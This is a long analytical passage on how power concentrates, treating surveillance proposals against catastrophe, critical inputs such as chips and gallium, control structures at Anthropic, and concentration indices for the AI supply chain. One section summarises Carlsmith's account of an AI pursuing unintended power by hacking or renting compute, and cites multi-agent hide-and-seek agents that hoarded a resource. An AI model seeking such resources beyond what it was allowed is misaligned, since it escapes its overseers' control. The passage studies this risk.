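He also describes vulnerabilities that don't involve individuals with unusual motives. If a nuclear first strike could disarm the other side, two ordinary governments might each attack for fear that the other would attack first. Destructive power would be highly concentrated, and watching private citizens more closely wouldn't help. Devastation could also come from many small harms, as with a much worse form of global warming, or from an accident that nobody foresaw.

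Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He considers two ways of protecting a vulnerable world general enough: policing that can stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and global governance that can compel states to cooperate. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious activity. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

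This would be an enormous concentration of power. Bostrom accepts that it could help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also observes that one dominant superpower could be enough if the only aim were to prevent devastation. He takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

### Fragmented power as protection

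Many people draw the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. They argue that a catastrophe requires someone with enough power to cause it, so a world where nobody has that much power can survive any one person's malice or mistakes. Living things and market economies often work this way. An animal rarely dies because it loses a cell, and people in a city can usually still buy bread after one bakery fails.

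Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a version of this argument in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that help with defence without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, early detection of viruses in wastewater, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from public instructions. He thinks democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently.

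Buterin also argues that central authorities are often the source of danger. He cites the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so the second example is stronger. It shows how one authority's mistake can spread to everyone who relies on it.

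For destructive power, "fragmented" has to mean that each actor can do only limited damage. If each of the world's eight billion people had a bomb that could destroy a city, destructive power would be perfectly even, but this is the kind of scenario Bostrom warns about. The argument for fragmentation works only where people's ability to protect themselves spreads at least as fast as their ability to attack.

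Easy defence doesn't necessarily spread power, either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest formula that can favour one side. Suppose the richer side would get 90 per cent of the output if both fought equally hard. With resources of 150 and 50 and an exponent of 1, it now has to spend only about 24 on fighting, and it keeps 81 per cent of the output. If the poorer side had the same advantage instead, the richer side would keep just 25 per cent. Easy defence therefore protects whoever already has the most. Buterin recognises this problem and says he wants the kind of defence found in democratic Switzerland, not the castles of feudal lords. An air filter that any family can buy is closer to the Swiss kind than a missile shield, which only one government can afford.

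### The case for some enforcement

Defenders of enforcement reply that cheap weapons of mass destruction would overwhelm dispersed protection, because people would need a defence against every weapon that anyone could build. A filter that stops viruses, for example, does nothing against drones. Nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous design, or of an AI system that can produce one, either. Also, even if a defence exists, installing it everywhere takes time, and somebody has to keep the weapon out of circulation until then.

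An invented example shows how good the defences would have to be. Suppose 1,000 groups could each build a weapon that would devastate civilisation, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in any year. If defences stopped 99 out of 100 attempts, the risk of a successful attack would be about 1 per cent a year and about 63 per cent over a century. Stopping 999 out of 1,000 would reduce the risk over a century to about 10 per cent.

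But an enforcer has to meet a similar standard. If it prevented every attack but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the risk of tyranny over a century would also be about 10 per cent. Unless tyranny is less bad than the attacks it prevents, the enforcer would have to be even more reliable than this to be worth having. No government has existed long enough in its present form to show that it is that reliable.

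Enforcement might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises many of the people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death. Repression plausibly makes some people hate the society around them, but a novel is not evidence of how often this happens.

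The effect would also have to be large to matter much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives would reduce the risk from cheap weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. That is because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, and in most of those cases halving the number of potential attackers would make no difference. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk only slightly.

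Ćirković's other proposal is to map technologies in advance, so that people can recognise a black ball before they draw it. This would remove much of the need for surveillance, but would-be attackers might also use a good map to find dangerous technologies. Bostrom supports a related policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he doesn't think it is enough if attack has a permanent advantage over defence.

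### What each side assumes about attack and defence

The case for fragmented power depends on the assumptions that ordinary people will eventually be able to afford defences that can beat attacks, and that these defences will arrive in time. It also depends on a single successful attack doing limited damage, because dispersed defenders will sometimes fail. These assumptions are reasonable for many cyberattacks, since victims can often restore their systems from backups, but much less safe for a pathogen that spreads around the world from a single release.

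The case for concentrated enforcement assumes that, for at least some weapons, attack will still take fewer resources than defence after people have had time to respond. It also assumes that the enforcer can find attackers before they act, which is easier if they need a large building than if they need only a kitchen. Finally, it assumes that the public could still restrain the enforcer. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because an enforcer strong enough to overpower every hidden group could probably overpower its critics too.

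Timing matters to both constructive and destructive power. Bostrom doubts that governments could build surveillance or global cooperation systems after a danger became obvious, because a blog post could spread the destructive method within days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. That speed would also make it harder to put air filters in every school.

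Neither author applies one policy to every weapon. Buterin says he would support a way to pause AI if he became convinced that it required something stronger than legal liability. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval each week. This could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each body would have a great deal of blocking power, because it could veto most advanced computing. But none of them could use the chips to attack anyone, or keep them running without the other two.

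Bostrom also suggests measures that stop far short of watching everybody. For example, laboratories could buy synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning machines that make it. Such controls concentrate much less power than universal surveillance and are easier for outsiders to check, so they seem the better choice wherever a weapon depends on something scarce. They can't stop a weapon made from common materials such as glass and batteries. Restricting DNA synthesis would also give the few remaining suppliers power over every biologist who needs synthetic DNA.

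## Control of critical resources as a test of power

A DNA supplier's power over biologists would come from controlling something they need. Most attempts to find out who is powerful similarly infer what people could do from what they control. Nobody can observe an ability directly, because it is a fact about what would happen if someone tried, but inspectors and auditors can at least roughly count chips, power stations, money, weapons, data and staff.

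Some critical resources are much easier to count than others. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI supply chains, Akimitsu (2026) cites Sastry and colleagues' view that compute is easy to detect, quantify and keep from people. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is, using shipping records, inventories and a location feature in the chip itself. Nobody could do the same for data, which people can copy without leaving a trace, or for the loyalty of staff. Analysts who rely on counts will therefore tend to overrate the resources that are easy to count.

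Measuring someone's power by adding up their resources would repeat the error Morriss identified of equating power with its means. To use resources as evidence of power, an analyst has to work out what the holder could do with them and what the holder could stop others from doing.

### Four questions

The reasoning from a resource to power has four steps, which an analyst can put as questions:

1. Which activity matters?
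2. Which inputs can that activity not do without?
3. How fast could people replace each input if they lost it?
4. Who decides on its use?

An input is critical to an activity if the activity needs it and nobody can replace it quickly. Whoever decides how a critical input is used has power over the activity, even if they take no part in it.

Suppose the activity is opening a new AI data centre in the United States. It needs electricity, and Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. A new transmission line can take four to eight years. These delays can hold up a project even if no company has a large share of the electricity market. Grid operators and officials decide which connections to approve, and a list of the country's richest companies would not include them.

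The answers are different for gallium, a metal that some chips need. Nearly all of it comes from China, whose government began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. Companies produce the metal, but Chinese officials decided whether an American buyer could get it. The answer to the third question is more encouraging for the buyer. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores and has no deposits of its own, so other countries are short of refineries rather than ore. Akimitsu concludes that people created this concentration and could undo it by building refineries elsewhere.

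Whether anyone controls a critical resource depends on how narrowly the analyst defines it. If the resource is "metals", nobody controls it, because metals come from all over the world, but a chip factory cannot use iron in place of gallium. Defining the resource as one bakery's bread makes every bakery a sole supplier, even though its customers can buy bread elsewhere. Akimitsu's rule is to draw the boundary where substitution becomes hard.

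What an input costs is a poor guide to whether it is critical. In Akimitsu's model, a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to θ, the input's share of that cost:

percentage rise in the product's cost = θ × percentage rise in the input's price

If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by only 0.1 per cent. Without gallium, however, the factory could not make the chip. Akimitsu infers that the danger is losing the input, not paying more for it. This is right for ordinary price rises, but a supplier who can refuse to sell can also use that threat to demand a much higher price. If the price of gallium rose a thousandfold, the chip would cost about twice as much, and a desperate buyer might pay that.

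### What writers on AI count as resources

Several writers have listed the resources that would bring power in a world with advanced AI. Their lists differ mainly because the writers have different activities in mind.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave an early and very general list of what an AI system would try to obtain if it pursued goals its designers did not intend. He defined power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so he looked for things useful for almost any goal.

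| Work | Whose power it concerns | Resources it names |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | An AI system seeking power that its designers did not mean it to have | Money, material goods, compute, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour, social influence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | States competing with one another | AI chips, along with the capability of the AI systems that run on them |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A country or company with an early lead | Rare earths, semiconductor materials, sites for power generation, patents, influence over regulation |

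Hendrycks and colleagues argue that wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but that AI can turn capital into labour. If AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, a country with few people and many chips could outproduce a populous one. They compare chips to uranium in the nuclear age and identify Taiwan, where many of the chips are made, as a source of danger.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* focuses more on resources that a leader could take before anyone else saw their value. A company might quietly buy land suited to power stations, or put solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear. The paper cites Russia as a precedent. Russia increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land. But this is one favourable example, and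 Spain and Britain also seized enormous territories and lost most of them.

Each list answers only the second question, so none is a complete test. Carlsmith comes closest to answering the other questions. He notes that an AI system could get compute by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing it, and that manufacturing would be slow because a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Hacking and renting would give the system control of machines it did not own. His longer list of ways to gain power also includes secrecy, coordination and destructive capacity. These are abilities, so anyone who counts them as resources has to observe them some other way.

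Lists of physical things also leave out law and belief. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. A court's right to close a data centre is authoritative power, but an inventory of the building would not include it. Carlsmith's "social influence" covers some of this gap, but it would be the hardest item on his list to count.

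Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which a resource mattered to agents who had no direct use for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over the walls with a ramp, the hiders began to lock the ramp away before the game got going. The ramp was useful to the hiders only because locking it away kept it from the seekers, so an analyst who looked only at what the hiders could build would have missed why they did this.

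### Average shares can mislead

A simple model separates the two reasons for holding a resource. Suppose each unit of AI services requires one unit each of chips, electricity, data and engineers. The economy has 100 units of each input, so it can produce 100 units of AI services. If the supply of any input falls below 100 units, output falls to the level of the scarcest one.

A conglomerate that controls 20 per cent of every input can make 20 per cent of the output on its own. If it withdraws its inputs, the rest of the economy can still make 80 per cent.

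Suppose instead that one company controls all the chips and nothing else. It can't make anything alone, because it has no electricity, data or engineers. But if it withdraws its chips, nobody else can make anything either.

| Holder | Chips | Electricity | Data | Engineers | Average share | Output alone | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
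| Chip owner | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Uneven holder | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 60% |

The conglomerate and the chip owner have similar average shares, 20 and 25 per cent, but very different powers. The conglomerate has constructive power and a modest ability to hold others back, while the chip owner has complete blocking power but no constructive power. The uneven holder also averages 25 per cent, but what it can do differs from both.

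In this model, the amount a holder can make alone depends only on its smallest share of any resource. The uneven holder has 10 per cent of the engineers, so it can make 10 per cent of the output. The damage it can do by withdrawing depends only on its largest share. It has 40 per cent of the chips, so the others can make only 60 per cent of the output without it.

Blocking power also does not add up to 100 per cent across holders. If four companies each controlled one input completely, each could stop all production but could not produce anything alone, just as a voter under a unanimity rule can veto a motion but not pass one alone. A small share of each of the other inputs would make a large difference to such a company. If the chip owner acquired 20 per cent of the other three inputs, it could make 20 per cent of the output by itself and still stop all the rest, although its average share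 of the inputs would rise only from 25 to 40 per cent.

The model assumes that the remaining holders work together, which rivals may refuse to do. It also assumes that no input is in surplus. If the economy had 150 units of electricity but needed only 100, someone who controlled a third of the supply could withdraw all 50 units without reducing output.

### What a substitute changes

Suppose engineers find a way to use older chips, which other companies own, and these can support 60 per cent of present output. If the chip owner withdraws, output now falls to 60 per cent instead of zero. The chip owner still has every modern chip and still cannot make anything alone, but its blocking power has dropped from 100 to 40 per cent. The older chips would not help against a withdrawal by the conglomerate, because the others would still be short of electricity, data and engineers.

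If the four inputs could completely replace one another, output would depend only on their total. The chip owner could then make 25 per cent of the output alone, and the others could make 75 per cent without it. The average share measures a holder's power correctly only in that case.

Substitutes usually take time to appear. Suppose none exist when the chip owner withdraws, but other companies can then add enough capacity each year to support another 20 per cent of normal output. Production is zero in the first year, 20 per cent of normal in the second, and back to normal in the sixth. The total loss is three years' output, which a year's stockpile of chips would have reduced to two. By the sixth year the chip owner has no blocking power left, so its threat is most useful before it is carried out. China's export controls on gallium give other countries a similar reason to build refineries.

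Evidence from disasters suggests that the model is fairly realistic over short periods. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat's finding that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers suffered large losses, mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace. Disruption from the 2011 earthquake in Japan spread through supply chains to both suppliers and customers, and noticeably affected the whole economy. Over longer periods, people redesign products and find other suppliers, so a model with fixed proportions exaggerates how much a resource's holder can block.

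The same arithmetic applies to workers. If all the engineers belonged to one union, a strike could stop all production. If AI systems could do 90 per cent of the engineers' work, the same strike would reduce output by only 10 per cent. The AI systems would need chips, so the chip owner could gain some of the bargaining power the engineers lost.

### Ownership and control

Control of a resource is the practical ability to decide how it is used and who may use it. The owner often has this ability, but a tenant can decide what happens in a building that belongs to someone else. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show how far control can be separated from ownership.

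On 26 October the AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust would elect most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company would have five classes of common stock and sell only one of them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and could do so without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent vote.

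Members of the public could therefore own a large part of the company and have almost no say in how it trains its models or who may use them. If the founders agree, their 50.1 per cent of the votes decides any question that needs a simple majority, however the other 49.9 per cent is cast. An analyst who measured power by share of ownership would greatly overestimate the public's power.

The founders' control has limits. The trust has a role in choosing directors, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it would also run the company once enough founders had left. Until then, he thinks, the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Who has control therefore depends on the decision and when it is made.

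Anthropic in turn relies on equipment it does not own. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. A lease lets the company decide what runs on the machines, but the owners keep some blocking power because they can decline to renew.

In the other case, a customer did not fully control what it was paying for. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the two sides later failed to agree on terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then designated the company a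 supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider keeping Claude in its systems a danger to national security. A customer might worry about relying on a product partly because the supplier can still influence it. An army can decide alone how to use a rifle it has bought, but when it uses a company's AI model, it also depends on how the company trained the model and on any changes the company makes later.

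The ruling does not measure Anthropic's influence, because having enough reason to see a danger is a lower bar than proof that Anthropic would or could disrupt a military operation. In August a judge in San Francisco had found that a separate designation, made under another law, was unlawful. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticises the appeals court in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the range of conduct that can make a supplier a risk.

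Still, both sides in the dispute used blocking power, and neither needed to own the other's resources to do so. Anthropic refused to consent to two uses of its models. The Pentagon withheld its business from Anthropic and told its contractors to do the same in their work for the Pentagon.

### Skill and consent

Some scholars attribute the American defeat in Vietnam to a "conversion failure", meaning that the United States had enough power but lacked the will to use it. In *Power analysis*, a set of encyclopedia entries on power in international relations, Guzzini (2010) objects that this kind of explanation can fit any result, because analysts can attribute a victory by the side with more resources to those resources and a defeat to its lack of will.

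Whether a resource gives its holder power also depends on what other people want. Guzzini retells an example from Bachrach and Baratz in which a sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier, he may stop because soldiers obey sentries, in which case the gun made no difference. If he would rather die than turn back, the sentry can kill him but cannot make him obey. Luxembourg does not fear France even though France has nuclear missiles.

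The four questions can account for much of this objection. Skilled staff are an input, so a company with chips but no engineers lacks an input it needs. Consent is part of the question of who decides. A general decides how an arsenal is used only as long as soldiers follow orders, so an analyst needs to check whether they would before answering "the general."

The objection is also stronger against claims about constructive power. Building a data centre requires skill and willingness from thousands of people, while refusing to sell a metal requires very little of either. Even a refusal needs some cooperation, because customs officers have to enforce an export ban and smugglers may get round it. To counter smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues make tracking central to their plan for keeping chips from terrorists.

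Guzzini objects to explanations that fit any result. To avoid this problem, the analyst should also predict what will happen, and by when, before a supplier withdraws an input. If the analyst predicts that chip production will fall within a year and it doesn't, the input was not critical. The analyst should not then defend the claim by saying that the supplier lacked resolve.

### Whether one resource can stand in for another

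A good is fungible if people can exchange it freely for another without losing value, as they can with banknotes. Guzzini argues that the resources behind power are much less fungible than banknotes, so nobody can add them up into a single score. Dahl called trying to do this the "lump fallacy".

The French political thinker Raymond Aron explained why the comparison between power and money fails. People can use money to compare very different things because each has a price, but politics has no such common scale. Guzzini asks how much a population of a billion counts for compared with running a world reserve currency, and no market sets the relative value of the two.

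The average share in the four-input example measures constructive power on the assumption that the chip owner can swap chips for the other inputs, one unit for one unit. The owner could then trade three quarters of its chips for a quarter of each of the other inputs and make 25 per cent of the output alone, which would match its average share. But the swap would also reduce its blocking power from 100 to 25 per cent. Real owners of a scarce input may prefer to keep it, or may find that nobody will sell them the inputs they lack.

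The political scientist Robert Art, who debated the point with Baldwin, replies that national leaders can sometimes roughly estimate one another's capabilities. Guzzini accepts this but thinks it answers a different question. If leaders agree on who is strong, their estimates rest on a convention, which lasts only while they share it. The convention affects how states behave, since they treat a recognised great power with more caution, but it does not help predict what a chip factory will do when its gallium runs out.

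Looking at one activity at a time avoids the need for exchange rates between resources. But Guzzini warns that if every judgement about power applies only to one relationship and one issue, researchers may no longer be able to say who governs a society as a whole. An analyst can recover part of that larger picture by looking for inputs that many important activities share, such as electricity.

Compute may be becoming a resource that can be converted into many other things. This is the best argument for treating AI chips as a currency of economic power, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The same chips can run a system that writes software or one that plans deliveries, while gallium is useful only to people who make certain products. If AI systems can do most kinds of work, chips will convert into more things than most resources do, but not into everything. A company with a million chips still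 has to wait for its grid connection, and it cannot use them to overrule a court unless officials stop enforcing the court's orders.

### When the critical input changes

Carlsmith notes that the tasks that bring power can change dramatically with technology and society, so any list of critical resources goes out of date. Analysts therefore have to date each assessment and repeat it when a new process or supplier appears.

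Some shortages disappear once people have a strong enough reason to overcome them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of copper. Solar farms covering 2 per cent of the oceans would need about 20 billion tons of it, three times the amount in all known and estimated deposits. But the continental crust holds about 130 trillion tons at low concentrations, so better mining could remove the limit. The paper adds that it is hard to find a historical case of people using up all the reserves of a rare and valuable mineral.

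This weakens the same paper's warning that a leader could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by securing rare earths and semiconductor materials. Control of minerals lasts only until rivals open other mines and refineries, unless the leader can also stop them. Claims on places look more durable, because a rival cannot create another site with the same sunlight or the same position in space. Buying early matters in both cases, because someone who foresees which input will become critical can acquire it while it is cheap and nobody has a reason to object.

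Temporary control of a resource could also be enough if events moved very fast. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, a rival that waited five years for a grid connection would miss the equivalent of fifty years of progress at the present pace. AI might shorten the wait by speeding up construction, but it would do less to speed up official approval.

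## Indices of concentration and what they show about AI

An analyst who knows which resource matters and who controls it can list the holders and their shares. An index of concentration reduces this list, which may run to thousands of lines, to one number. Different indices leave out different information, so one can rise while another falls.

### From a list of shares to one number

If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the simplest index of concentration is the largest holder's share, 40 per cent. Competition authorities often add up the shares of the few largest holders instead, which gives 90 per cent for the top three. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues object in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) that the number of holders to include is arbitrary and can change the result.

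The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share. It is the sum of their squares:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000. If shares are expressed as fractions, this market scores 0.30 and a monopoly scores 1. Squaring the shares gives large holders most of the weight, so the company with 40 per cent contributes more than half of the total and the one with 10 per cent contributes a thirtieth. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold they set in 2010 was 2,500.

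The inverse of the HHI is easier to picture. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal companies.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the holders' shares are. If we pick two of the four companies at random, allowing the same one twice, their shares differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. Dividing that by twice the average share (2 × 25) gives a Gini of 0.25. The coefficient is 0 when all holders are equal and close to 1 when one of many holders has everything. The share of the top tenth of holders is a rougher measure of the same inequality, and it makes sense only when there are many holders.

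Now suppose the two smallest companies merge.

| Index | Before (40, 30, 20, 10) | After (40, 30, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 40% | 40% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| Effective number of equal holders | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The HHI rises by twice the product of the merging shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. American authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, so this one would need a strong defence. But the Gini falls, because the three remaining companies are closer in size than the original four were. Someone who tracked only the Gini would conclude that the market had become more equal, although customers now have three suppliers instead of four.

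### Control through chains of ownership

All of these indices treat the listed holders as independent, but one holder may own another. Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of a holding company, which owns 51 per cent of a bank. The family has a claim to only 26 per cent of the bank's profits, but it can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the bank's.

Two of the measures that Abeltino and colleagues review follow such chains. The Net Control index, which Brancaccio and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the smallest percentage of shareholders who together hold a chosen portion of all control, such as 80 per cent. A lower number means more concentration. Brancaccio and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of the world's shareholders control more than 80 per cent of listed capital.

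The other measure, network control value, applies to each holder separately. It is the value of the firms a holder controls directly plus the value of everything those firms control. If the holding company is worth $1 billion and the bank $10 billion, the family's network control value is $11 billion. Using this approach in 2011, Vitali and colleagues found that 737 holders, about 0.6 per cent of all shareholders, controlled nearly 80 per cent of the revenue of transnational corporations. Most of the 737 were large financial intermediaries.

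The sum counts some control more than once when two firms own each other, because each firm's total includes the other's. Vitali and colleagues therefore subtract the control that circulates in these loops. Their corrected measure still treats anyone with less than a majority stake as having no influence, which is a poor assumption for a company with scattered owners, where someone with 30 per cent of the votes usually wins. An index built from equity stakes would also miss special voting shares like the one at Anthropic.

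If the shares in the merger example are votes, combining two of them can raise the HHI while removing the largest shareholder's advantage. Suppose shareholders with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the votes in a company are deciding a motion that needs more than half. If each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, the largest shareholder has a 5 in 8 chance of deciding the result. The next two have a 3 in 8 chance each, although their shares differ, and the smallest has a 1 in 8 chance. If the two smallest agree to vote as one, any two of the three remaining blocs can win, so each has a 1 in 2 chance of deciding the result. Counting the two smallest as one shareholder raises the HHI from 3,000 to 3,400.

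### Counting links in the AI industry

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) applied several of these indices to the companies that build, supply and use AI. They started from 36 large model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, a program searched Google for each developer's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then read the resulting articles, press releases and blog posts twice and listed the relationships they described, such as an investment or a supply contract. The researchers tried to verify 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found an error in one, and could not check the other four.

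The concentration figures cover only established ties between companies. If several documents report the same kind of tie between the same two companies in one month, they count as one link, and the tie counts again if it is reported the next month. A company's share is its part of all these links, whatever they are worth. Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, which prepares training data, therefore counts the same in a given month as a small firm's contract for a chatbot.

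| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Top tenth's share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 0.012 | 83 |

The Gini for the whole network is very high, while an HHI of 0.020, or 200 on the 10,000-point scale, would count as very low in a merger case. These results can both be correct. If 50 equal companies share all the links in an industry, the Gini is 0 and the effective number is 50. Adding 950 companies with almost no links raises the Gini to about 0.95, but the effective number stays at 50 because the square of a tiny share is close to zero. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) explain the difference the same way in *Economies of Open Intelligence*,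 noting that the HHI emphasises the leaders while the Gini takes in every participant.

The AI network looks much like this example, with a core of several dozen well-connected companies and thousands that appear only a few times. The top tenth contains about 368 of the 3,677 companies, too many to be a small clique. The Gini can also be low in the cases that matter most for power. A market split equally between two companies has a Gini of 0, although its HHI is 5,000.

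Cen and colleagues also tracked the indices from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini and the top tenth's share fell in the first year but rose over the whole period, and they conclude that concentration is increasing. However, the effective number of companies also rose, which means the HHI fell. The Gini and the effective number both rise when the number of leading companies and the number of small ones grow together. If 4 equal leaders and 4 negligible companies become 10 equal leaders and 90 negligible ones, the Gini rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the effective number from 4 to 10. Inequality across the industry has increased, but more companies share the lead, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that one or two will dominate.

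The method may have produced some of the concentration it found. Every search names one of 36 developers, and companies chosen this way would look central in almost any industry. The study treats the effective number of 28 for models, which is below 36, as a sign that the model supply chain is concentrated and that coverage is good, but that number could also reflect where the search began. More press coverage of AI could also have raised the Gini by adding hundreds of companies that appear only a few times.

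In other ways, the HHI understates concentration. Each link joins two companies, so no company can have more than half of all the link ends. Even if every link ran to Nvidia and the other ends were spread over hundreds of companies, the HHI would be only just above 0.25. These figures are not comparable with the 1,800-point threshold for mergers. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

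### What sales show instead

Compute and hardware look much more concentrated when measured by market share. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia chips made up 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone puts the HHI at 6,889 or more, so the effective number of sellers is at most 1.5, compared with 18 companies in the network of links. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the same article, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

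TSMC is not among the 15 companies with the most links in the supply-chain study. One reason may be that the searches started from model developers, so they probably found fewer of the links between chip companies. A count of links also gives no extra weight to a supplier that is hard to replace, while market share gives at least some indication of how much others depend on it.

Akimitsu gives similar shares and names where they come from. They vary a lot in quality:

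- **AI chips.** One firm supplies about 86 per cent, by analysts' estimates.
- **Advanced chip manufacturing.** Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips. The figure goes back to a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it describes a country, not a company.
- **Advanced packaging.** TSMC does about 90 per cent of the work of joining logic and memory into a finished AI chip, according to the market research firm TrendForce. This gives an HHI of 8,100.
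- **Cloud computing.** The three largest providers have 63 per cent of revenue, according to Synergy Research Group, and the HHI is 1,410.

The cloud figure is based on revenue from all cloud services, so shares of AI compute may differ. If three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, its HHI is at least 1,480, and it could be much higher if one of them is far ahead of the others. But even the least certain of these estimates would have to be badly wrong for the HHI of chips or packaging to be below 1,800.

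### Where the market ends

Akimitsu finds that concentration is modest among AI models and rises towards the chips and minerals they depend on. The ranking depends on how one defines each market and who counts as a holder.

The index for models uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. In July 2026, the largest developer had 19 per cent of usage and the HHI was 1,149, equivalent to almost nine equal companies. But Chinese models had about 66 per cent of usage and American models 33 per cent. Treating each country as one holder raises the HHI to about 5,400, equivalent to fewer than two equal holders.

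The more useful figure depends on who could decide to withhold the models. Counting China as one holder makes sense for gallium, because its government decides on exports. Chinese AI companies, however, compete with one another, and these models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A 66 per cent share of usage therefore gives China much less blocking power than the same share of a metal would.

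The choice of data also affects measured concentration. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter for their study because its users and models are too unusual. They instead counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022, but have since lost much of that share. Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17 per cent of downloads, American developers 16 per cent, and people with no affiliation 34 per cent. Many of those unaffiliated people had adapted someone else's model, so crediting the original developer would change the shares.

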